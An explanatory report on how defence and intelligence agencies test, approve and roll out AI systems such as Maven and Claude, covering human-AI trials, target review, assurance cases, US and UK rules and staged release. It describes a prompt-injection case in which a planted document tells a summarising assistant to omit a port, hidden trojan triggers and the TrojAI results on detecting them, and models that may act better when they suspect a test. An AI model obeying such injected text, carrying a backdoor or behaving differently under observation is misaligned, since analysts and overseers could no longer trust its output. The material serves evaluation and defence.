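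The Ukrainian figures are newly published but date from early in the war, so they are weak evidence of Maven's accuracy today. More recently, a Maven algorithm recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Manson says accuracy at sea is still well short of what anyone would want, and that a drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a vessel with only one camera.

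The National Academies consider it certain that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that the military's usual nine-point scale of technological maturity can hide this problem. A system can reach level 7 with a prototype demonstration in an operational environment and still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

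Since no test can cover every condition, an agency should also test how fast it can fix a model that performs poorly in new conditions. It could give the developers of the Case A model 500 labelled images from an unfamiliar region and time how long they take to restore recall to 90 percent. If they need three weeks, the model would be little help in the first days of a war there.

### Trials with and without AI

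An agency can't predict how well people and a model will do together just from how accurate each is separately. Suppose analysts are right on 84 percent of images and a model on 60 percent, as in the Maven tests. Suppose also that each image has two possible answers and that the analysts' errors are independent of the model's.

| Who is right | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Both | 50.4% |
| Analyst only | 33.6% |
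| Model only | 9.6% |
| Neither | 6.4% |

If analysts could always tell which answer was right when they disagreed with the model, they would be right 93.6 percent of the time. If they followed the model in a third of disagreements, regardless of which answer was right, they would be right 76 percent of the time, which is worse than working without it. Only the analysts are right in 33.6 percent of cases, and only the model is right in 9.6 percent. The model therefore helps only if analysts are more than 3.5 times (33.6 ÷ 9.6) as likely to follow it when only it is right as when only they are right.

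*Over-reliance* means following the system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. An agency needs to measure both, because a warning that makes analysts more sceptical may reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, joined ODNI in asking companies for a way to make such measurements. The programme, MYSTIC DEPOT, seeks benchmarks and a test system that works with any company's AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). Experts would use the system to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on workload, usability and mission performance. The system must also simulate network failures and run automated attacks. According to Peck's *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI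 models work as planned* (2026), the results must show what counts as a good score and be easy for decision-makers to act on.

Companies had about two weeks, until 24 March, to reply. The request shows what officials want but doesn't show that anyone can supply it. Software can run tests and record results, but people still have to write realistic tasks, build reference answers and find enough analysts to set the human baseline.

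#### A trial for Case B

Suppose 24 analysts each summarise eight folders of reports, four with the assistant and four without. The testers decide at random which four folders each analyst summarises with the assistant. If the analysts chose for themselves, keen ones might use the assistant more often or save it for easy folders, and the testers could mistake the analysts' skill or the easier folders for a benefit of the assistant. Because every analyst works with and without the assistant, differences in ability largely cancel out.

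All the drafts have the same deadline. Testers should remove any formatting that reveals which drafts involved the assistant, so that experts can mark them blind. The main outcomes might be the share of drafts with a serious error, the share of important facts included, and the time taken. The experts also mark the assistant's unedited drafts to measure how well the AI performs alone.

To measure over-reliance, testers can plant a serious error in each of 48 of the 96 drafts the assistant gives to analysts. If analysts leave 18 of those errors in place, they miss about 38 percent of such errors, with an interval from 25 to 52 percent. The interval should be wider if a few careless analysts account for most of the misses. To measure under-reliance, testers can count the correct and important statements analysts delete.

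The assistant could still be worth using even if analysts miss 38 percent of its serious errors. If it normally makes a serious error in 10 percent of its drafts, 3.8 percent of finished drafts will contain one, and analysts working alone might produce a higher share. The 3.8 percent figure assumes that analysts are as careful in daily work as in a trial, which is optimistic, and that they add no serious errors of their own.

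#### Results so far

Some evidence comes from military planners, artillery units and pilots. In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, human staff using traditional methods produced three plans of attack in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Not all of the AI's plans would have worked, according to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*.

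These figures compare people with software, so they don't show whether planners do better with AI than without it. They also leave out the time needed to check the plans. If one officer needed five minutes to check each of the ten plans, checking them all would take 50 minutes. The agency should measure the time until a commander has a plan that someone has checked.

*Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports a result closer to the mission. Using the Maven Smart System, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the best artillery firing efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. That saving would be a very large benefit if AI caused most of it. But CSET also credits leaders who understood the technology, military operations and contracting, and a comparison with past units can't separate the leaders' contribution from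 the software's.

TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes an example of under-reliance. When DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot turned the assistant off before it could help. In a randomised trial, that pilot's results should still count in the group given AI. Leaving out everyone who refuses to use a tool would make it look more helpful than it will be in service.

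An agency cannot tell from these results how much intelligence analysts would gain from an assistant like Case B. It needs to run a trial with its own analysts.

### Human review at the pace of the Iran campaign

A person who makes the final decision can still have little chance of noticing an AI system's mistake. Yet militaries often respond to concerns about AI errors by saying that a person makes the final decision. The US military says this about its commanders. Air Force Times reports that every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times says it leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

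The 2026 campaign against Iran put this kind of review under unusual pressure. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) says US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the United States had not carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history.

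Claude's role was narrower than these numbers might suggest. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that language models were speeding up the processes that lead to a decision, not finding targets in images.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each check could have taken longer because many people can work at once and staff may have checked some targets before the campaign began. If each target needed 30 minutes of one person's time, the review would take 500 hours of work, or about 21 people working around the clock. A large headquarters could probably manage that. The pace alone doesn't show whether review worked, because the strike totals don't record how many people checked each target or how long they took.

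Reviewers come under more strain if output rises faster than their number. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that Manson thinks the ability to verify them is eroding. With the same 500 hours of work, reviewers would have six minutes for each of 5,000 targets. Suppose 2 percent of proposed targets are invalid, and reviewers catch 90 percent of these when they have 30 minutes per target but only 60 percent when they have six.

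| Targets a day | Invalid targets | Invalid targets that pass review |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 40 |

Five times as many targets would lead to 20 times as many undetected errors. The error and catch rates are invented, but an agency can measure real ones in an exercise by planting invalid targets and varying how much time reviewers have. Kane and Chaudhry warn that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates may encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine. An exercise can also test for this by giving some reviewers the same targets in plainer form.

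More time helps reviewers only if they have an independent way to judge the answer. In *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), Air Force official Luke Cropsey argues for keeping uses of AI narrow so that operators still have a good sense of what the results should look like. Operators can more easily check whether a picture contains a tank than whether hundreds of targets are in the right priority order.

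The strike that hit a school in Minab raises the same problem. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that US investigators considered American forces likely responsible, and summarises Los Angeles Times reporting on failures in ageing databases. Such failures can mislead planners with or without AI, and they don't establish that AI caused the error. But they show a weakness of human review, because a person who checks a target against the same outdated record will confirm the mistake. Some targeting experts hope that automatic comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps would flag such cases. An exercise should therefore include targets whose official record contains an error that a reviewer could find by checking other sources.

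### Decoys, deceptive inputs and poisoned data

Adversaries also try to fool AI systems deliberately. The Department of Defense requires that tests of how well a system withstands attack cover four techniques used against AI. *Evasion* means deceiving the system with misleading inputs, *data poisoning* means tampering with the data used to build or test it, *interrogation* means querying the system to learn about it, and *extraction* means getting information out of it.

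To test evasion in Case A, the agency can give a red team, which plays the adversary, a budget for paint, nets and decoys. The team should see which vehicles the model found and then try again, as a real adversary would after losing some vehicles. Suppose the team's best net cuts recall from 90 percent to 30 percent. Overall recall will be 60 percent if the adversary covers half of its launchers and 30 percent if it covers all of them. Testers should report the 30 percent separately, because if they average it with ordinary results, they are assuming that the adversary will rarely use its best method.

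A red team's result is a minimum estimate of the danger, because another team might find a better method. The 299-draft rule from earlier doesn't protect against an adversary, because an adversary who finds a working attack can keep using it.

In Case B, an adversary might plant a document that it expects the agency to collect. The document could contain false facts or a *prompt injection*, which is text that instructs the assistant to do something, such as leave out any mention of a certain port. Testers can add such documents to some of the folders and count how often the assistant follows the instructions. They should also count how often analysts notice, because someone who reads only the summary won't know that the port was left out.

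Poisoned data are harder to test for because the attack happens before the agency receives the model. Developers often start from public datasets or from models that other organisations have trained, and no single organisation can fully check that material. An attacker who gets into this supply chain can insert a hidden trigger.

### What TrojAI found about hidden triggers

A model with a hidden trigger, often called a *trojan* or *backdoor*, behaves normally until a particular feature appears in its input. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that sorts soldiers from civilians but treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. If the test images don't contain the patch, the model can pass every test, no matter how many images are used.

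IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020, looked for ways to find poisoned models before anyone uses them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Test teams built clean and poisoned models, and research teams submitted software to tell them apart. The test teams ran the software on models the research teams had not seen.

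Two approaches did best:

- *Weight analysis* looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison. It becomes much less effective on large models.

- *Trigger inversion* works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It needs much more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew.

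In one round with language models, the four best detectors scored a perfect 1.0 on the accuracy index used in the polygraph review. But the triggers and the responses they produced were fixed phrases, and each trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. A real attacker could instead use an idea or the context of a conversation as the trigger, and Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete against such attacks on today's largest models.

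The testers also tried the four detectors on 12 models whose triggers were less reliable. The scores varied widely, and the worst was about 0.5, no better than guessing. But in an earlier round with models that answer questions, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05 when the triggers became less reliable. Twelve models are too few to say how often the larger drop would occur, but attackers have good reason to try less reliable triggers, because a trigger that works 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

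Knowing the trigger makes detection much easier. In tests on 40 language models, researchers trained simple detectors on the models' internal activity, using examples with and without each trigger, and the median score was 0.993. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't assemble those examples, so this result is more useful for recognising a known attack than for discovering a new one.

Reese and colleagues found that clean models often develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An adversary can exploit these much like planted triggers, so a detector that flags a clean model may still have found a real weakness. But false alarms were a persistent problem. If one model in 100 is poisoned and a detector catches 90 percent of poisoned models but wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones, only about 15 percent of the models it flags will be poisoned.

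Detectors also tended to overfit to the models they were trained on, and a method that worked on images often needed much more work before it was useful on text. An agency should therefore test its detector on the kind of model it plans to use. For example, one team could plant triggers in some copies of the model, and another team that doesn't know the triggers could try to pick out those copies.

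If the detector then flags the model the agency meant to use, replacing that model is safer than repairing it. TrojAI's teams could weaken many triggers but found no way to be certain that a repaired model was clean.

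## Deciding whether to field the system

By now the agency has an estimate of recall from a sample, marks from experts, and results from an operator trial and a red team. None of these results is enough on its own to decide whether to use the system, and averaging them would make no sense. An *assurance case* combines them in a structured argument that the system is fit for a stated use. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

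The argument is often the weakest part of an assurance case, because it contains the assumptions. For example, evidence that recall was 98 percent on the test images supports the claim that recall will be about 98 percent next month only if next month's images resemble the test images. Whoever writes the assurance case has to state that assumption.

### A short assurance case for Case A

Suppose the developers want approval for the claim that the model is fit to choose which 5,000 images analysts open each month, in every region and in all weather. This claim holds only if several other claims are also true.

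| The claim needs this to be true | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answers are right | Two experts labelled each image, and ground photographs confirmed a sample | The photographs show only places the agency can reach |
| The model flags most important images | Sampling put recall between 85 and 96 percent | This assumes few misses among images with very low scores |
| It works in all weather | Recall was 98 percent in clear daylight and 58 percent in haze or poor light | The second figure contradicts the claim |
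| It works when an adversary hides equipment | The red team's best net cut recall to 30 percent | This contradicts the claim, and a better net may exist |
| Analysts find more with it than without it | A one-month trial | Other months may bring different weather and targets |

The argument is that if the labels are right and the model flags most important images wherever and whenever analysts use it, analysts who open its top 5,000 images will find more of them than they do now. Two rows of the table show where this argument fails, so the evidence doesn't support the claim.

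The agency can wait for the developers to improve the model, or it can approve the model only for selecting which images analysts open, and only for images taken in clear daylight over the regions tested. An analyst must open an image before anyone acts on it, and nobody may treat a lack of flags as evidence that a site is empty.

The daylight limit removes the conditions in which recall was poor. The rule about missing flags covers the nets and the low-scoring images. The model will still miss hidden launchers, but if people follow the rule, no one will conclude from a missing flag that there are none. A commander who sees no flags at a site for a month will be tempted to break the rule, so the software should mark hazy images as "not searched" instead of leaving them blank.

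Developers who want approval will look for evidence in favour, so somebody outside the project should try to disprove the claim in each row and should get credit for succeeding.

### Acceptance criteria, current practice and the cost of delay

Before the test, the agency should set its acceptance criteria and decide what it will do for each possible result. In Case A, it might require the lower limit of the confidence interval for recall to be at least 80 percent in each kind of weather. If the test set contains 800 important images in clear daylight and 200 in haze or poor light, and the intervals are 97 to 99 percent and 51 to 65 percent respectively, the model passes in daylight and fails in haze or poor light. An official who chose the criterion after seeing these results could cite the overall recall of 90 percent and approve the model for all these conditions.

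Some results will have an interval that spans the limit, such as 75 to 88 percent. The agency should decide before testing whether such an unclear result counts as a pass or a failure. It could reasonably count as a pass for a tool that only sorts a queue, but it should count as a failure if errors can kill people.

The model's real competitor is whatever the agency does today, which also makes mistakes. Suppose analysts currently pick 5,000 images a month from a list of known sites, and the trial gave these results:

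| | Images opened | Important images found now | Found with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 4,000 | 250 | 600 |
| Haze or poor light | 1,000 | 50 | 40 |

Using the model for everything would raise the monthly total from 300 to 640, so rejecting it outright because it misses things would leave analysts with a method that misses more. Using the model only in daylight, and keeping the list of sites for hazy images, would raise the total to 650. The difference in haze, 50 for the list and 40 for the model, could easily be chance, but the agency has no evidence that the model helps there.

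Officials can also estimate how many important images analysts would miss because of a delay. The narrower use finds 350 more a month than current practice, so if the model is sound, another three months of testing would mean missing about 1,050 images that the model would have helped find. But if the model has a hidden fault that makes analysts find 200 fewer images a month than they do now, and nobody notices for a year, fielding it would mean missing 2,400. Assuming the extra testing would certainly reveal such a fault, the delay is justified only if the chance of one is above about 30 percent.

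If monitoring would expose the fault within a month, fielding a faulty model would mean missing only 200 images, and delay would make sense only if the chance of a fault were above 84 percent. An agency that can catch mistakes quickly therefore has less reason to delay. This calculation works because both errors are measured in missed images. It can't be used when a fault might lead to a strike on the wrong building. A limited release, the subject of the next section, can reduce the harm from either mistake.

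### The rules in the United States

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum and directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires their AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", which leaves each agency to decide what it requires and under which conditions. The claim in an assurance case has to state both.

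The memorandum gave the Secretary of War, working through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. White House officials review the methods before any publication, which the memorandum calls for only "where appropriate". No public version appears to have come out by early December, so outsiders can't tell whether the agencies missed the deadline or kept the methods secret.

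A September executive order told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The order did not change existing AI regulations.

Another order, signed three days before the memorandum, set up classified benchmarking of AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this benchmarking measures cyber capabilities. The benchmarking may show that a model is good at breaking into networks, but not whether it writes accurate intelligence summaries.

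#### What Congress requires

Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to create a team that will develop a standard method for assessing AI models. The section is reproduced in ETO AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).

| Deadline | Duty under Section 1533 |
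|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name lead organisations for different uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems |

The framework must include performance standards and test procedures, and the level of assessment must depend on the risk of each use. To count as "major", a system must have at least 500 users in the department a year, among other conditions. Maven meets that threshold with its 30,000 users, but a Case A model that served 40 analysts would not, even if their reports led directly to strikes. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an error could do.

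Section 6602 directs the intelligence agencies to identify widely used AI systems that other agencies could reuse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Reuse saves money, but an agency with different targets or terrain needs its own assurance case.

Section 6603 requires testing standards proportionate to risk for common uses, including translation and object detection. It also extends the intelligence agencies' AI policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models running on classified networks. This extension would cover many versions of Case B. The text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* contains no deadline for the standards.

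#### The 30-day target

The Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 required adoption of leading models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are written into law. Memorandum 11 calls for broad access to leading models "without delay". It contains no one-month rule, although Kane and Chaudhry also attribute one to it.

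The board can't waive either Section 1533 or the law requiring the Pentagon's operational test office to approve test plans for major weapon programmes. It could presumably waive much of the department's own manual on operational tests of AI. The dates also fit together badly, because the 30-day target took effect about 17 months before the deadline for the assessment framework. Developers will release several generations of models in that time.

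#### The British approach

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its main rules for AI in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The document covers AI systems from planning to retirement and turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into duties for project teams. It sets no deadline for adopting new models. The parts of the ministry that use AI must appoint senior officers responsible for applying the principles, so project teams know whom they need to persuade.

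Kane and Chaudhry complain that Memorandum 11 names no office responsible for assurance. This is slightly unfair, because the memorandum does say who must write the test methods. But it doesn't say who must run the tests, or provide money for them.

British defence also has long experience of safety cases, which are similar to assurance cases but older. But in 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, and an official review later found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A project could still produce whatever evidence JSP 936 requires without anyone reading it sceptically.

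### Who is left to do the testing

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's independent check on operational testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop work that the law doesn't require and to cut its staff. In his memo, he projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would improve readiness and efficiency, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

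The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its figures add up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Military Times puts the starting figure at 126. By either count, the office had about half its original posts or fewer in January 2026.

The number of programmes DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because the office merged some entries when it reviewed the list, as its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) explains. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. As a result, troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding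 weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

In its annual report, DOT&E judged the tests adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. These results are similar to those of the previous nine years and don't show a collapse in testing. Some ratings were low because systems reached users before any operational test. In 10 of its 28 evaluation reports, the office had too little data for a full assessment.

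DOT&E found four of 11 systems (36 percent) operationally effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. With only 11 systems, the confidence interval runs from 15 to 65 percent, so this is little evidence of a decline. The report also covers a fiscal year that ended four months after the cuts began, and most of its systems are conventional weapons and equipment. If someone measures the effect of the cuts on AI, it will show up in later data.

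Other offices that might fill the gap are small or don't exist yet. The GAO found that the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, as reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that this office does much of the assurance work in practice and had lost staff in the spring. They added that the department still had not set up the Section 1533 team, which was due in June.

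Finding out who is in charge has also become harder. In November 2026 Pentagon spokespersons declined to tell Vincent who runs the Maven Smart System, and the Super Intelligence Office's website listed only two of its leaders. An assurance case needs a named official who accepts it and answers for the decision. The Pentagon may have such an official, but Congress and the companies that supply the software have good reason to want the name.

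Automation may eventually replace some of the lost testers. But cutting testers before reliable automated tools exist could leave the military with neither, according to War on the Rocks (2025).

### The dispute over speed

Officials who want faster fielding have a serious argument. If AI protects soldiers and makes strikes more precise, as Memorandum 11 says it can, people die while a working system waits for approval. Slow procurement is also a problem. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that 79 major weapon programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capability, up from 10 years in 2019. An AI model would be obsolete long before then. Before the renaming, the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, said it took "calculated risks" to overcome bureaucratic inertia.

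Some uses carry so little risk that long testing would be a waste. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, according to Fortune (2026). Even if staff spent another 20 hours checking every statement, they would save 175. Michael's figures are an example rather than a measured result, but an office could check them within a week or two.

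People also blame testing for delays that start elsewhere. According to GAO, tests often reveal that a programme's plans were unrealistic from the start. GAO recommends involving testers earlier and testing in repeated short cycles. The Department of Defense fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly recommends putting operators alongside developers early, when faults cost less to fix.

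The critics mostly accept that the old system was too slow. Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of many barriers "long overdue" and want quicker security approval, which can take 12 to 18 months. They distinguish this approval, which covers whether software would endanger the network it runs on, from *capability evaluation*, which tests whether the software does its job. A targeting model could be secure and still mistake a bus for a missile launcher. They would therefore keep capability evaluation independent, whereas the Pentagon now relies heavily on tests supplied by the companies selling the models.

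The Patriot air defence system is a warning example. In 2003 it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their operators had learned to trust them. Decades of testing didn't prevent these deaths, which is a reason to doubt that testing can solve the problem, but also a reason not to field a much less predictable system after 30 days.

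Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute go further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones, and have used talk of an arms race to justify lower standards. They think democratic institutions should decide how much risk is acceptable. An assurance case could be an example of what they describe if it used "robust" or "aligned" where an engineer would expect a failure rate. Stating the limits in numbers, and having officials who answer to elected leaders approve them, would prevent that.

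Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven and is hard to dismiss as an opponent of military AI, told Breaking Defense that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen" (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). But he thinks Memorandum 11 emphasises the right things about testing and isn't a dramatic break with earlier policy. He has also suggested training people to test AI within military units, because sending every update back to a central facility would be too slow in a war (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*).

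In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials also find more agreement than the argument suggests. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, sees mostly continuity but doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry it out. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends accepting more operational risk while modernising testing instead of gutting it.

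Much of the disagreement stems from differences in how soon a mistake would show. If a report to Congress contains a wrong figure, someone who knows the right one is likely to complain. Nobody will complain about a launcher that the Case A model never flags, and a badly chosen target may look like a success in the records. Fielding first and learning from experience therefore works for the report, but in the other two cases, testing before fielding may be the only time anyone looks for the error.

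Thirty days can be enough for a useful test if the agency has prepared. In the Case B trial described earlier, experts would mark 192 drafts by analysts and 96 unedited drafts by the assistant. If two experts spent an hour each on every draft, marking would take 576 hours, or about two working weeks for eight experts. The analysts could write their drafts in the first week. But the folders, reference answers, acceptance criteria and eight experts would all have to be in place on the day the model came out. An agency that only starts recruiting experts that day will miss the deadline or skip the test.

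## Releasing in stages

Releasing a system in stages limits the damage if its approval turns out to be wrong. Suppose the Case B assistant invents a source in one draft in 200. If 40 analysts each write ten drafts a month with it, about two drafts a month will contain an invented source. If 40,000 analysts start using it at once, about 2,000 drafts a month will.

A cautious release has four stages. The table shows how they might work in Case A. The limits are examples, and the agency should set its own before each stage begins.

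| Stage | What the agency learns | To advance | To step back | Who approves the advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: the model flags live images, but analysts don't see the flags | Recall, number of flags a day and breakdowns on live data | Recall in daylight is clearly above 80 percent for two months | Recall drops, or flags exceed the daily limit | Head of testing |
| Advice with full review: analysts see the flags and open each image before anyone acts on it | Whether analysts find more with the model | They find more than before and reject most planted false flags | They find less than before, or start accepting false flags | Head of the analysis unit |
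| Limited release: a few teams or regions | Whether the gain survives with ordinary staff and no engineers nearby | Every team gains | One team does worse, or the model misses something it found in tests | Official who accepted the assurance case |
| Wider or more consequential use | Rare failures and adversaries' reactions | A new assurance case supports each new use | Errors do more harm than the assurance case assumed | Official who answers for the new use |

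A senior official should have to sign off before the model moves to the next stage, but moving it back shouldn't require that approval. If the number of flags triples overnight, the supervisor on duty should be able to switch the model off and explain later. Each stage also needs an end date, because otherwise a pilot can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### Shadow running

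Shadow running tests a system on real inputs without putting operations at risk. In Case A, it can include the hazy images for which the agency refused approval. In Case B, the assistant and the analysts draft summaries from the same folders, and experts mark both sets. Because the folders are real, they give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, which matters if it behaves better when it suspects a test.

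Agents are harder to test in shadow running because they can't send requests to other people or systems. An agent that needs a document from another office can't continue without the reply, so testers see the request it tried to send but can't observe what it would have done afterward.

#### Capture-recapture

During shadow running, analysts and the model search the same images separately, so the agency can estimate how many important images both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations with the same method, *capture-recapture*. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

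Suppose the agency brings in extra staff for a month. Analysts working without the model find 400 important images. A separate team opens all 10,890 of the model's flags and finds 900. The two searches have 360 images in common.

The model therefore found 360 of the analysts' 400 images, or 90 percent. If those 400 are typical of all important images, the model's 900 are also 90 percent of the total:

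estimated total = 400 × 900 ÷ 360 = 1,000

The recall estimate is 360 ÷ 400, or 90 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 87 to 93 percent. An agency that lacks the staff to open 10,890 flags can still calculate it. In the earlier example, opening 3,000 random unflagged images showed only that recall was above 48 percent.

But the analysts' 400 images may not be typical. People and models both tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the recall estimate too high.

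| Situation | Analysts find | Model finds | Both find | Estimated recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analysts' finds are typical | 400 | 900 | 360 | 90% | 90% |
| Analysts find important images only in clear daylight | 400 | 900 | 392 | 98% | 90% |
| Another 500 important images are too well hidden for either | 400 | 900 | 360 | 90% | 60% |

The agency can deal with the second situation by estimating recall separately for each kind of weather. It would then see that the analysts had found nothing in haze, so it had no recall estimate for those conditions. The third situation produces the same counts as the first, so no calculation on them can reveal it. To detect it, the agency needs a search with different weaknesses, such as one that locates sites from intercepted messages.

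The estimate would instead be too low if analysts spent most of the month on hazy images, where the model is weak.

The agency also has to decide what to do with the 540 important images that only the model found. Keeping quiet about a launcher near friendly troops to protect the measurement would be indefensible. The separate team could wait until the analysts finish each day's images, then pass on anything urgent and log it. A few of the model's outputs would then affect decisions, but the recall estimate would still be sound. If a warning can't wait that long, the team should interrupt the analysts and leave that image out of the count.

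### From advice to wider use

Full review produces evidence about the reviewers as well as the system. In Case B, analysts might spend 40 minutes checking each draft in the first month and ten minutes in the third. Either the drafts have improved or the analysts have stopped checking carefully, and planting errors in the drafts can show which. Some errors also get through review from the start. In the trial described earlier, analysts left 38 percent of the planted serious errors in place.

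For a limited release, the agency should choose the first teams at random, since volunteers may be unusually keen. Suppose eight teams will eventually use the Case A model, and two start each month in random order. The agency can use the teams still waiting to estimate how many important images analysts would have found without the model in the same month. Random order doesn't help if only one team covers a snowy region, so the agency should do shadow running in that region first.

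Wider use and more consequential use are separate changes. Giving the Case A model to 400 more analysts, who still open every image, increases the number of errors but not the harm from each one. Letting its flags steer a drone's camera, or add sites to a list of possible targets, could do much more harm even with no new users. An agency that makes both changes at once won't know which one caused a problem.

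### Versions, rollback and working without AI

Each output should have a record of what produced it. In Case A, the record should include the model version and the threshold. In Case B, it should also include the instructions given to the assistant and the databases it could search. If the agency later discovers that one version misread dates, it can find every summary that version helped to write.

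A new version should run in shadow beside the old one. Suppose the two disagree on 1,500 of a month's million images. Analysts open only those:

| | Images | Important | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new version flags | 800 | 60 | 740 |
| Only the old version flags | 700 | 20 | 680 |

The new version finds 40 additional important images and adds 60 false alarms. The agency can choose between the versions by looking only at the images on which they disagree, without knowing the recall of either.

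*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version. The agency has to keep that version installed, or have a contract that stops the supplier from withdrawing it, and it should practise switching back. An old model may no longer work if the image format has changed. Rollback also doesn't correct reports already sent, like the false one about the Chinese ship, so the agency needs a list of who received each report and a way to correct it.

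Sometimes there is no earlier version to return to, because an agency has to remove all of a vendor's products. Claude was already running on classified networks as part of Maven when a dispute arose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from all national security systems. A federal judge ruled in August that the department's actions were "illegal and baseless", but the ruling came too late for an analyst who needed a summary in March.

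The Pentagon responded by signing up more suppliers. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, called it irresponsible to rely on any one partner (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). A second supplier's model is a good fallback only if the agency has already tested it on the same job. Otherwise it is a new system and should go through shadow running.

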